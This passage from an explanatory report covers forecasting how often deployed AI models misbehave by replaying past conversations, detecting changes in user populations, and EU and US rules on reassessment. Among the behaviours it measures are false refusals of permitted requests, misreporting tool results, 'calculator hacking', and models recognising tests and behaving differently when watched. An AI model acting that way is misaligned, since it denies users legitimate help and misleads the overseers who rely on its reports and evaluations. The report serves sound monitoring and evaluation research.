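Williams and colleagues also tracked weekly rates of each behavior during the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They left out GPT-5.4 because its sample covered only two weeks. For the median behavior, the rate varied more within a single model's deployment than between successive models. Among the behaviors that varied most, however, the largest changes came with new models.

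At face value, this means that a typical behavior's rate in a model's first weeks may be a worse guide to its rate in later weeks than a developer would assume from the unchanged model name. But OpenAI edited system prompts and made other adjustments during those periods, so some of the variation that looks like a change in users may come from those changes.

Some of the week-to-week variation must also be due to chance. GPT-5's 200,000 conversations covered about 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week, so a behavior with a rate of 10 in 100,000 would appear once or twice a week. One extra conversation may be enough to double the rate from one week to the next. The researchers dropped weeks with unusually small samples, which helps with the worst cases but not with rare behaviors in ordinary weeks.

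A developer can replay conversations from a long window, which covers more kinds of request and more of the year, or from a short, recent one, which should look more like the traffic after release. The researchers used long windows and later concluded that recent conversations might have worked better. For GPT-5.4, that would have meant favoring conversations from late January over those from mid-December.

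### A mild test of population shift

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had largely the same kind of users, using the same product a few weeks apart, and the mix of requests doesn't usually change much in so short a time. At the pace Chatterji and colleagues measured, the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work would rise by about 4 points in ten weeks. Even if a behavior occurred only in those messages, a rise from 73% to 77% would increase its overall rate by only about 5%. A shift in requests could change a rate 2.5-fold in ten weeks only if it involved a much narrower group of requests that was growing quickly.

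Larger shifts are most likely in the traffic the study left out. The hospital in the office-assistant example would be an enterprise customer or use a product built on the API, and its nurses might well attach patient records. When the nurses started using the assistant, its false-refusal rate rose 4-fold, a larger change than any that Williams and colleagues could trace to new conversations. Temporary Chats may also differ, because people who want no record of a conversation may be discussing something they would otherwise keep to themselves.

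New features can also change what people ask for more abruptly than a new model name does. Williams and colleagues caution that their results "should not be read as evidence of robustness" to sudden changes in what a model can do. If the next version of ChatGPT could book medical appointments, replaying last month's conversations wouldn't show how it handled booking requests, because few users would have made them.

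### Conversations from 2023 and 2024

WildChat is a harder test because its users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a free public website instead of in ChatGPT, two to three years before the traffic that the researchers wanted to predict. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each replay 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with the same models' rates in real traffic.

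Forecasts from the older conversations, which came from another website, were off by 2.44-fold on average, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. The difference is too large to be chance, but it is small for such old data, since the average error was only about 1.4 times as large. Forecasts from recent traffic already had sizable errors, mostly because of the environment.

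WildChat was less useful for comparing models. Using it to predict which of two models would show less of a behavior gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five models, including OpenAI's older o3, and 19 behaviors. Their forecasts were off by less than a factor of about 11 in 95% of cases. That is a wide margin, but the rates ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to several in 100, so a forecast that far off can still distinguish a behavior that occurs in a few replies per 100,000 from one that occurs in a few per 100. Messages from WildChat even elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although the people who wrote them had never used a model that did this. Some of a model's failures evidently depend more on the model than on who is talking to it.

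The errors were much larger for six behaviors that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as promising to work in the background or misreporting what a tool returned. WildChat contains few agentic conversations. In about 67% of the sampled conversations, the user sent at most two messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll report that forecast errors for these six behaviors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across all eight forms of misalignment they tracked. If the eight average 3.6, the six can't average much more than 5 on the same scale. A few behaviors with rates close to zero may have inflated the 37-fold figure. Forecasts for these six were also significantly worse on a separate statistical score, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

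Outside researchers face another difficulty because developers don't usually publish a model's full reasoning. When the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the average error for misalignment rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. For most of the other behaviors, an outside group could forecast nearly as accurately from the replies and tool calls alone.

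WildChat is also public, so it can be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to draw out serious misbehavior. Ranking the 11 models by their WildChat results and by their Petri scores gave the same order for 53 of the 55 pairs.

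That agreement looks better than what Lum and colleagues found, which was that the least biased model on standard tests was often not the least biased on writing tasks. But a broad measure of misalignment may mainly separate newer, generally better models from older ones. If so, a ranking on that measure could stay the same despite a large change in prompts, even though a ranking on one narrow behavior would not. Sheahan and Carroll suggest something similar and acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favor OpenAI's models.

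### Making the replay realistic

Agents are the hardest systems to replay because their runs depend on files and services outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to simulate the tools. They gave it the original conversation with its tool results, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls, and read-only access to some network services. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, using another model to judge which of two versions of each task was real and which was simulated. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

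OpenAI used this method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks before releasing Astra. It counted 34 actions by Astra that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 by Sol. The simulated version passed as the real one 42.6% of the time, so this replay was somewhat easier to spot. OpenAI presents the result mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because its engineers and customers give the models different work. A forecast based on one company's staff has the same weakness as the office assistant's March test, which covered only software firms.

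Realism also matters because, if a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, a higher rate of bad behavior in production could be mistaken for an effect of new users. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use, it labeled as tests 5.38% of real conversations, 5.12% of simulated ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of those from each group of conventional evaluations. School assignments explain some of the mistakes on real traffic. Without being asked, GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning in only 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, however, Astra's card reports signs of such awareness in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic, which came from several models. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found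 it in 41.1% of Astra's runs in deliberately difficult scenarios, and in 50.6% when Astra reasoned for as long as it could. Replaying real conversations therefore greatly reduces the problem for ordinary chat but has not removed it for newer agents.

### Checking a forecast after release

A forecast can be checked only if the measurements stay comparable until the real rates are known. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published the day before the researchers registered their first predictions, forecast that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with the harassment policy, a failure rate of 46.6 in 100,000. The researchers' later, more realistic simulation predicted 36.5, and the measured rate was 63.4. If the graders were the same, the later simulation was less accurate for this behavior than the original.

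The next forecast was never properly checked. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) used conversations with GPT-5.4 to predict that GPT-5.5 would produce 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. It called the method "still experimental" and said its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could no longer fairly compare the April forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates.

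The July system card for GPT-5.6 forecast about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol. Its simulations found no significant difference in harassment between Sol and GPT-5.5, yet the April forecast for GPT-5.5 had been more than six times as high. The conversations had changed between April and July, but in the earlier study a change in conversations caused at most a 2.5-fold difference. Most of the gap probably comes from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment.

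The newer simulation seems more accurate. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misalignment, and much of the error for disallowed content was consistent with chance. As errors from the environment shrink, changes in the conversations will account for more of the remaining error. OpenAI has said it will prioritize checking its forecasts in future system cards, which will require keeping an old version of the graders and the simulation running alongside the new one.

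## Detecting that the population has changed

Replaying old conversations gives a useful forecast only while people keep having similar ones. To detect when this stops, a developer can compare prompts from the time of an evaluation with recent ones. This doesn't require grading any replies, so the developer can easily repeat it every week. The comparison can show that the prompts have changed, but not whether the model now refuses, flatters or misleads people more often.

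### Telling old prompts from new

One method is to train a classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) describe the procedure in *Failing Loudly*, which tested ways of detecting changes in image data. The developer splits the old prompts and the new prompts in half, trains the classifier on the first half of each and tests it on the second. If nothing has changed, the classifier will be right about 50% of the time. On 1,000 test prompts, its accuracy would rarely exceed 53% by chance, so 55% is good evidence of a change.

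The developer can then read the prompts that the classifier most confidently labels as new. Rabanser and colleagues did the same with images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose training and test portions are meant to be alike. Many of the images their classifier labeled most confidently were sixes, which leaned slightly further to the right in the training portion.

However, a classifier may separate the samples using clues that make no difference to how the model treats the prompts, such as a product name that didn't exist in March or a template that one busy customer pastes into every message. Near-perfect accuracy also makes it hard to reweight an old result, because it means the old sample contains almost nothing like the new prompts. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026), old and new prompts were so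 easy to separate for three of four safety classifiers that every weight hit its lower limit, and the correction stopped working without any warning.

### Measuring the distance between two samples

Other methods put a number on how far apart the samples are. They start from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each prompt, arranged so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares average similarities:

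MMD² = average similarity among old prompts + average similarity among new prompts − 2 × average similarity between old and new

If both samples come from the same population, an old prompt is about as similar to the new prompts as to the other old ones, and the distance between the samples is close to zero. To decide what counts as a large distance, the developer shuffles prompts between the samples many times and records how large the distance gets by chance.

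A function called a kernel computes the similarity, and the developer chooses its width, which determines how quickly similarity falls as two embeddings move apart. The usual choice is the median distance between prompts. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) reports that, in tests on artificial embeddings, MMD detected every mild shift at that width but only 6.5% of them at a quarter of that width.

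Small groups are hard for MMD to detect at any width. If one group's share of the traffic grows by s and nothing else changes, then

MMD² = s² × D

where D is the squared distance between that group and everyone else. A group that grows from nothing to 5% of traffic produces only a quarter of the signal of one that grows to 10%. Growth from 1% to 3% produces 1/2,500 of D.

Seegmiller and Preum calculated their similarity scores for WildChat with *MAUVE*, a measure designed in 2021 to compare machine-written text with human text. It groups the embedded prompts from the old and new samples into clusters and calculates what share of each sample falls in each cluster. It then compares both sets of shares with a series of blends of the two, from almost all old to almost all new, and combines the results into a score. The score ranges from close to 0 for samples with nothing in common to 1 for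 identical samples.

MAUVE counts two prompts in the same cluster as the same, so it can miss fine distinctions. A nurse's question about a maximum dose and a question from someone planning an overdose may well fall in the same cluster. A developer also can't tell from the score what has changed. Random samples from the same population score slightly below 1, so a developer needs a baseline, such as the 0.96 for WildChat.

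The result depends heavily on the measure used. Seegmiller and Preum also tried perplexity, which measures how poorly a model trained on the old prompts predicts the new ones. By that measure, prompts from different types of user were slightly closer together than random samples were, although MAUVE showed a clear difference. They suggest that models have already been trained on so much text that they predict most prompts well.

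### Estimating the mix from labels

A developer who already has a classifier that sorts requests by kind can watch its outputs instead. In 2018, Lipton and two co-authors showed how to use such outputs to detect and estimate label shift, a change in how common each kind is. The hospital in the lung-scan example used the simplest case of this method to estimate how common a disease had become.

Suppose a topic classifier labels 90% of medical requests as medical, along with 2% of all other requests. If it labels 24% of September's traffic as medical, the estimated true share is (0.24 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) = 25%. This estimate will be wrong if the classifier no longer recognizes medical requests as well as it used to, for example because nurses write in abbreviations. The classifier will also give entirely new kinds of requests one of its existing labels.

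Companies that can't let their staff read users' messages need another way to label conversations. Anthropic introduced a system called Clio for this purpose in 2024. A model summarizes each conversation without identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title for each group. Analysts see the titles and sizes of the groups, but not the conversations. Grouping by similarity can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for. But Clio leaves out groups with too few people, so it can miss a new use at first. If each run forms new groups, a topic can also seem to shrink because the software has split it in two.

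Microsoft avoids the second problem by using the same labels every time. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026) describe its system, ProxyDrift, in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*. After each session, a language model inside the protected environment fills in 17 labels, such as intent, tone and subject area, and software adds four more, such as the language and the number of words. Only the labels leave that environment. For each label, the system measures the distance between real traffic and a test set, then compares it with the average distance after randomly shuffling the test set's shares:

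alignment = 1 − distance / average distance after shuffling

A perfect match scores 1, and a match no better than chance scores 0. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to labels experts consider important and less to labels that largely repeat one another.

Microsoft's handmade test set for creating Excel files scored 0.284 for how closely it matched a week of traffic from April 2026. A new set of about 1,000 artificial requests, generated to match that traffic, scored 0.917. The product's quality ratings were lower on the new set, with accuracy, for example, falling from 4.29 to 3.71 out of 5, so the old set had overstated the product's quality. The old set's makers wanted it to cover every function, not to imitate real use, so it may never have matched the traffic, and its low score isn't necessarily a sign of drift.

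The score compares one label at a time, so it can miss changes in how labels combine. Levit and colleagues also built a simpler generator that chose each label independently, so it could pair a legal document with a casual tone. Its test set scored 0.897, almost as high as the better generator's. Rare labels are another weak point. When the researchers turned labels into requests and labeled those requests again, common emotions usually got the same label, but rarer ones such as uncertainty were often labeled "neutral".

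### How well detectors work

Rabanser and colleagues altered sets of images in many ways, such as adding noise, rotating the images or removing some images from one category. The table shows how often each method detected a change, averaged over all the alterations.

| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on an existing classifier's outputs | 47% | 70% | 79% |
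| Classifier for old versus new | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD on compressed images | 43% | 61% | Not run |

Monitoring an existing classifier's outputs worked best, even for changes that broke the assumptions of label shift. Removing some images of one category, the alteration most like a change in the mix of users, was among the hardest to detect. The best method detected it 7% of the time with 100 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000.

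Tests on language-model prompts are more recent. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), Liu, Guo and Dong tried to detect people who send a model thousands of queries in order to copy it. They mixed such queries with ordinary ones and tested seven detectors on batches of 1,500 queries. The table shows three of the detectors. Mahalanobis distance measures how far prompts lie from the center of the old ones, and PRADA is an older method designed for images.

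| Detector | False alarms | Caught at 5% of traffic | Caught at 10% | Caught at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% |

Batch size made a large difference. In a separate test on some of the same data, when foreign queries made up 10% of traffic, MMD detected them 93.6% of the time in batches of 1,500 queries but only 4.8% of the time in batches of 100.

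These results probably overstate how easily MMD would detect new users. Each set of copying queries came from a narrow source, such as Wikipedia sentences or medical templates, while real newcomers ask about many things. New users may also resemble existing ones. When copying queries made up 1% of the reference sample, MMD detected them at 5% of traffic only 31% of the time. When they made up 5% of the reference sample, it almost never flagged batches that also contained 5%, and it falsely flagged most of the clean batches. For the same reason, a developer who keeps replacing the reference sample with last month's traffic could miss a slow change. Keeping the prompts from the time of the evaluation as a fixed reference is safer.

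Leong monitored the scores that safety classifiers gave to incoming prompts, comparing the latest 100 or 200 scores with an initial set. The method caught 86.8% of the artificial shifts. With 100-score windows, it raised an alarm after about 40 prompts on average. But most of the shifts replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, a change that safety classifiers are built to detect. On mixed production traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as common until Leong recalibrated the monitor on similar traffic.

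False alarms also add up. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate will go off two or three times a year even if nothing has changed. Testing 21 labels separately at that rate would produce about one false alarm a week.

### How many prompts it takes

If nurses grow from 1% to 3% of an assistant's traffic, a random sample of 1,000 prompts should contain about 10 from nurses before the change and about 30 after it. Chance would rarely produce a difference of 20, which is more than three times its standard error of about 6.

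But suppose the model refuses 10% of the nurses' requests. The later sample would then contain only about 3 such refusals, with a 4% chance of containing none. Three refusals in 30 requests are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 27%. The sample shows that there are more nurses but provides little evidence about how the model treats them.

To measure the nurses' refusal rate to within 3 points, the developer would need about 385 of their requests. Nurses send 3% of all requests, so the developer would have to sample about 12,800 to find that many. It takes less work to sort these automatically and grade only the replies to nurses. Waiting for the overall refusal rate to change would take far longer. If the model refuses 1% of everyone else's requests, the overall rate rises only from 1.09% to 1.27%. The developer would have to grade about 56,000 replies from each period to have an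 80% chance of detecting that rise.

These figures assume that the developer can recognize nurses perfectly. With the topic classifier from the earlier example, which catches 90% of the group and wrongly includes 2% of everyone else, the expected counts are 29 and 46 instead of 10 and 30. The increase from 29 to 46 is only about twice its standard error. Even after the growth, 19 of the 46 requests labeled as nurses' would be from other people, so the refusal rate for that label would be lower than the nurses' actual rate.

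### When a large shift is harmless and a small one isn't

How much a population change affects an overall rate depends on how the model treats each group, which these detectors don't measure. If a German software firm signed up and began sending a third of the office assistant's requests, all in German, any of these detectors would probably raise an alarm. But if the assistant wrongly declined 1 in 100 of those requests, as it does for other programmers, its false-refusal rate wouldn't change. The nurses' growth from 1% to 3% might go unnoticed, although it would triple the number of nurses' requests that the model refuses.

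Rabanser and colleagues found real examples of harmless shifts. The sixes in the two portions of MNIST almost certainly differed by more than chance, yet their check classed the shift as harmless. In another test, they trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and applied it to photographs taken from the other. Their method detected the change, but the classifier was just as accurate as before.

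In the WildChat experiments, the distance between sets of prompts was a poor predictor of how much performance suffered. Measured by MAUVE, prompts from different types of user were much more alike than prompts from different regions, yet models did almost as badly across types of user as across regions. The comparisons didn't cover refusals or sycophancy, but they are a good reason not to treat a high similarity score as proof that an evaluation is still valid.

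A more useful alarm would track the mix part of Kitagawa's formula, which stays at zero when German programmers replace English-speaking ones with the same failure rate. This alarm works only for groups whose failure rates the developer has already measured. For unfamiliar prompts, the developer can adapt a method that Rabanser and colleagues used, and check the model on the examples that the old-versus-new classifier scores as most likely to be new. The researchers needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the data. The failure rate on these examples can serve as a warning, but not as an estimate for all new traffic, because the most unusual prompts aren't typical.

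### Ruling out the model, the grader and chance

When a measured rate changes, the developer also has to check whether the users are the cause. A developer can look up whether it changed its own model, but outsiders have to test whether the model changed.

The cheapest test comes from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues. They send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply, and record the probabilities the model assigned to the likeliest tokens. The probabilities vary slightly even between identical requests, so the test compares averages from two periods. In the laboratory, it could detect a single step of extra training. Running it every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for an earlier method called model equality testing. That method compares 50-token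 answers to 25 prompts, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 public endpoints, addresses where a company serves a particular model, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes that the providers hadn't announced. Of these, 34 were to open-weight models, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two of the providers they contacted replied, but both declined to give details. The test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and a changed probability for one token doesn't mean that refusals have changed. The test also works only where the provider reveals probabilities, as 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through one large gateway did. It would probably miss a new filter that blocks medical questions but lets the letter "x" through. *AgentProv* (2026) takes a similar approach to agents,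 giving two services the same fixed scenarios and comparing how often they pick each option.

Rewording a grader's instructions can change a rate even if the model's replies stay the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), Zhang collected six models' replies to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them with 12 versions of its instructions, all using the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful replies varied by 24.2 points, from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 points. Much of the variation came from small differences in phrasing. Rates varied most for requests involving copyright (39.6 points) and did not vary for harassment.

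Zhang had no human labels to show which wording of the grading instructions was most accurate, but a developer can check whether the grader is a cause without knowing that, by saving the old replies and grading them again with the current instructions. If the old replies now get a different rate, the grader has changed.

A model's replies to the same prompt also vary by chance. For *The Instability of Safety* (2026), Larsen gave four small open-weight models 876 harmful prompts, repeating each prompt 20 times with different random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how much a model's word choices vary). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got more than one kind of reply (refusal, partial help or full compliance). With Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the most common label for its prompt 92.5% of the time.

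This instability affects individual prompts much more than overall rates, because many of the changes cancel out. Llama fully complied in 5.9% of cases, and in a test of 876 prompts with one reply each, random variation would typically move that rate by less than a percentage point. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a five-point rise on a test of that size, though it could easily explain a change from two refusals to four among 30 nurses' requests. Llama's labels varied between seeds for 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. Temperature is part of the system's configuration, so a provider who alters it has changed the system.

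Some of the variation came from the grader. When Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to a prompt, the grader still graded them inconsistently on 9 of 154 prompts. Copyright was the least stable topic here too, and 89% of copyright prompts fell below Larsen's threshold for stability. If new users made more copyright requests, the measured rate would change and also become less reliable.

### Dividing a change among its causes

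Often more than one thing has changed. If the developer has kept the old prompts and the old system, it can run both the old and new systems on both sets of prompts and grade all the replies with the same grader. Suppose the office assistant also got new instructions over the summer, and its false-refusal rates are as follows.

| | March prompts | September prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March system | 1.0% | 4.0% |
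| September system | 1.5% | 6.0% |

The rate rose by 5 percentage points, from 1% to 6%. If we change the prompts first and then the system, the prompts account for 3 points and the system for 2. In the other order, the system accounts for 0.5 points and the prompts for 4.5. Averaging over both orders gives 3.75 points to the prompts and 1.25 to the system. This average is called the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed as a way to divide the gains from cooperation. It also works for three or more causes, although the number of combinations to test doubles with each added cause.

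As with Kitagawa's formula, the average hides a difference between the two sets of prompts. The new instructions added only half a point on the old prompts but 2 points on the new ones, so they probably made the assistant more cautious with nurses. Reporting all four rates shows the developer this difference. An outside researcher can rarely fill in the whole table, because the March system may no longer be available.

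The developer can find which part of the new traffic caused a rise in failures by calculating each group's contribution separately. A group with a high failure rate is a possible cause, but something else about its requests may be responsible. The best check is to change the suspected cause and see whether the failures go away. Levit and colleagues tried this with questions about Excel files. Users gave more thumbs-down ratings than average to answers that depended on formulas, filters, charts or cell styling, although the differences could have been due to chance. The researchers then found that Microsoft's Copilot assistant never received some of this information because the software removed it to save space. After they restored it, 8 of 20 failed answers became satisfactory. That supports their explanation, though a few of the answers might have improved on a second attempt anyway.

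### Users whom the developer can't identify

All these methods are better at detecting new requests than new people. If one group of users replaces another but asks the same questions in the same words, a monitor that checks only messages would miss the change. The model may still behave differently if it is given stored profiles of the users, just as Claude Opus refused more questions from people who introduced themselves as less educated foreigners.

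Developers often don't know their users' race, religion, health or education, and they may not be allowed to infer it. European Union law prohibits companies from processing data that reveals race, religion or health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Substitutes for this information are crude. For example, Seegmiller and Preum treated each internet address in WildChat as one user, although everyone in an office may share an address and one person may use several.

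Protecting privacy makes small groups harder to detect. If a system reports only groups of at least 1,000 people, a group of 600 won't appear, however bad the model's responses to them are. Lowering the minimum would reveal more small groups but make it easier to identify the people in them.

A developer can get some of the missing information without reading anyone's messages. A hospital can tell the company that supplies its AI assistant how many nurses it employs. Volunteers can also state their background and agree to share their conversations, as the ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan did. Volunteers may differ from other users, but with enough of them the developer can measure a rate for each group without guessing who belongs to it.

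## Certifying a model before its users are known

A developer that detects a new group of users may not have to retest its model. That depends on what makes the original assessment lapse, which could be an expiry date, a change to the model or a change of users. Lawmakers have mostly relied on expiry dates and changes to the model.

| Rule | Date | Change to the model or system | Change of users |
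|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Four or five years for outside certificates, none for self-assessments | New assessment if the change is substantial | New assessment only if the intended purpose changes |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions | Updated report if the change is material | Updated report if use changes materially |
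| New York City law on hiring tools | One year | No trigger | No trigger |
| California's SB 53 | Yearly review of the largest developers' frameworks | New report for a new or substantially modified model | No trigger |
| US guidance on AI medical devices | No end date | New submission for significant changes outside an authorized plan | Monitoring recommended |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Before selling such a system, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements.

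*Article 10*, as published by the European Commission, requires test data to sufficiently represent the people whom the system will affect and to take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of its intended use. A provider that tested a hiring tool only on applicants for shop work in Dublin would have trouble showing that the tool was ready to rank engineers in Warsaw.

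The Act is less clear about what happens if the people change later. Under *Article 43*, a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Article 3* defines this as a change to the system that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage, gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples. Read literally, the definition does not count new users as a change to the system, so they require a new assessment only if they give it a new purpose.

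Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a retailer that buys a tool that has passed an assessment for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs, then uses it for every job the company advertises. Nobody changes the tool's code, data or settings. Schnurr considers it ambiguous whether this is a substantial modification, because both uses fall under the same entry in Annex III. Using the tool to choose staff for promotion, with new data and a feature that analyzes videos, would probably be one.

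Whether a tool needs a new assessment for a new group of people may depend on how the provider worded its purpose. A provider that wrote "applicants for entry-level retail jobs" would probably need one before the tool could rank accountants. A provider that wrote "job applicants" might not, but its original test data would have needed to represent all job applicants. Schnurr describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice, since it determines who bears the burden of reassessment later.

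Schnurr also proposes a list of changes that regulators could use to judge when a system's risks have changed. The list covers the model, the system around it, its safeguards and the organization overseeing it, but has no separate entry for a change in people or requests. Another of Schnurr's examples shows why such an entry might be needed. A hospital's warning system sets its alarms using risk scores from another vendor's software. That vendor recalibrates its software on more recent patients, an update it had planned for in its own assessment. The warning system now receives scores unlike those in its tests and may perform worse, even though nobody has changed it and possibly neither product has undergone a substantial modification.

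Some assessments also expire. Notified bodies are organizations authorized to assess other companies' products, and *Article 44* limits their certificates to four years for Annex III systems and five years for regulated products. But within Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can involve a notified body. Providers of all other Annex III systems, including hiring tools, assess themselves, so they have no certificate to expire.

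A notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider doesn't correct the problem in time. This applies whatever the cause, including new users, but someone has to discover the failure first. Article 72 makes providers responsible for this by requiring them to collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The EU recently replaced a planned binding template for monitoring plans with guidance, which is due by September 2, 2027. The duty to monitor remains, according to the law firm Steptoe. If the guidance covers only overall rates, a provider could follow it and still miss a group that the system works badly for.

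Under *Article 113*, as amended in July 2026, these requirements will apply to Annex III systems from December 2, 2027, and to regulated products from August 2, 2028. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national arrangements for assessment.

### General-purpose models in the EU

Most chatbots are not high-risk systems, so they have no conformity assessment to compare later uses with. Schnurr imagines a company that gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. If the company built a recruiting tool on it, the company would become the provider of a high-risk system. The legal position is less clear if human resources staff start asking the assistant to summarize and compare CVs but still rank the candidates by hand. The requests have then moved into a regulated field, although the model and the staff are the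 same.

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models also focus on the model. The law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models* that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has proposed ways to measure how much a modification changes a model's behavior, to help decide when the result counts as a new model. That question would not arise for an unchanged model that behaves differently because it has new users.

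The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) comes closest to having a trigger based on users, in its safety chapter on general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The code is voluntary, but CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that regulators will presume that companies following it comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including their argument that the model's risks are acceptable. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined that argument.

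The code's examples include a serious incident, a material change in the model's capabilities or tendencies, and a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems. Another is a development that undermines the evaluations' external validity, meaning how well their results apply outside the test. This is close to what it means for an evaluation to expire. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) notes that the code also requires evaluations to match the model's "expected use context".

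However, the code mainly covers severe risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and large-scale manipulation. A company would not have to update its report if its assistant began to decline more of its users' harmless questions. Signatories must also update reports on their most capable models every six months, but they can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. A signatory could therefore skip the update for an unchanged model with new users, and would then have to revise the report only if it noticed that use had changed.

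### Rules in the United States

New York City's Local Law 144 uses only a date to determine whether a bias audit is still valid. Under the law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio. Because the ratio measures demographic parity, it can change when one group's qualifications change.

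A yearly deadline is easy to enforce, but an employer that starts hiring for very different jobs a week after its audit can rely on the old figures for most of the year. An employer that has never used the tool can rely on an audit of other employers' data, so the figures may not describe its own applicants. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so a group of 399 people in a pool of 20,000 applicants could have no published ratio.

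State laws on the most powerful models focus on catastrophes. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The largest developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it every year. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The release report must state the model's intended uses, but developers don't have to write a new one when different people start using the model.

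New York State's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. The auditors could ask each year whether the users have changed, even if the developer hasn't released anything new. But these laws are aimed at catastrophes, so auditors have little reason to measure everyday refusals or flattery.

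US guidance on medical devices addresses population shift more directly than the laws on frontier models do, though it isn't legally binding. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't put an end date on its device clearances. Its 2024 guidance on "predetermined change control plans" explains how manufacturers can get planned changes to an AI device authorized in advance by describing each change and how they will test it. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends reporting performance for subgroups of patients and monitoring devices after sale for changes in inputs or patients that could affect performance.

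### Developers' own frameworks

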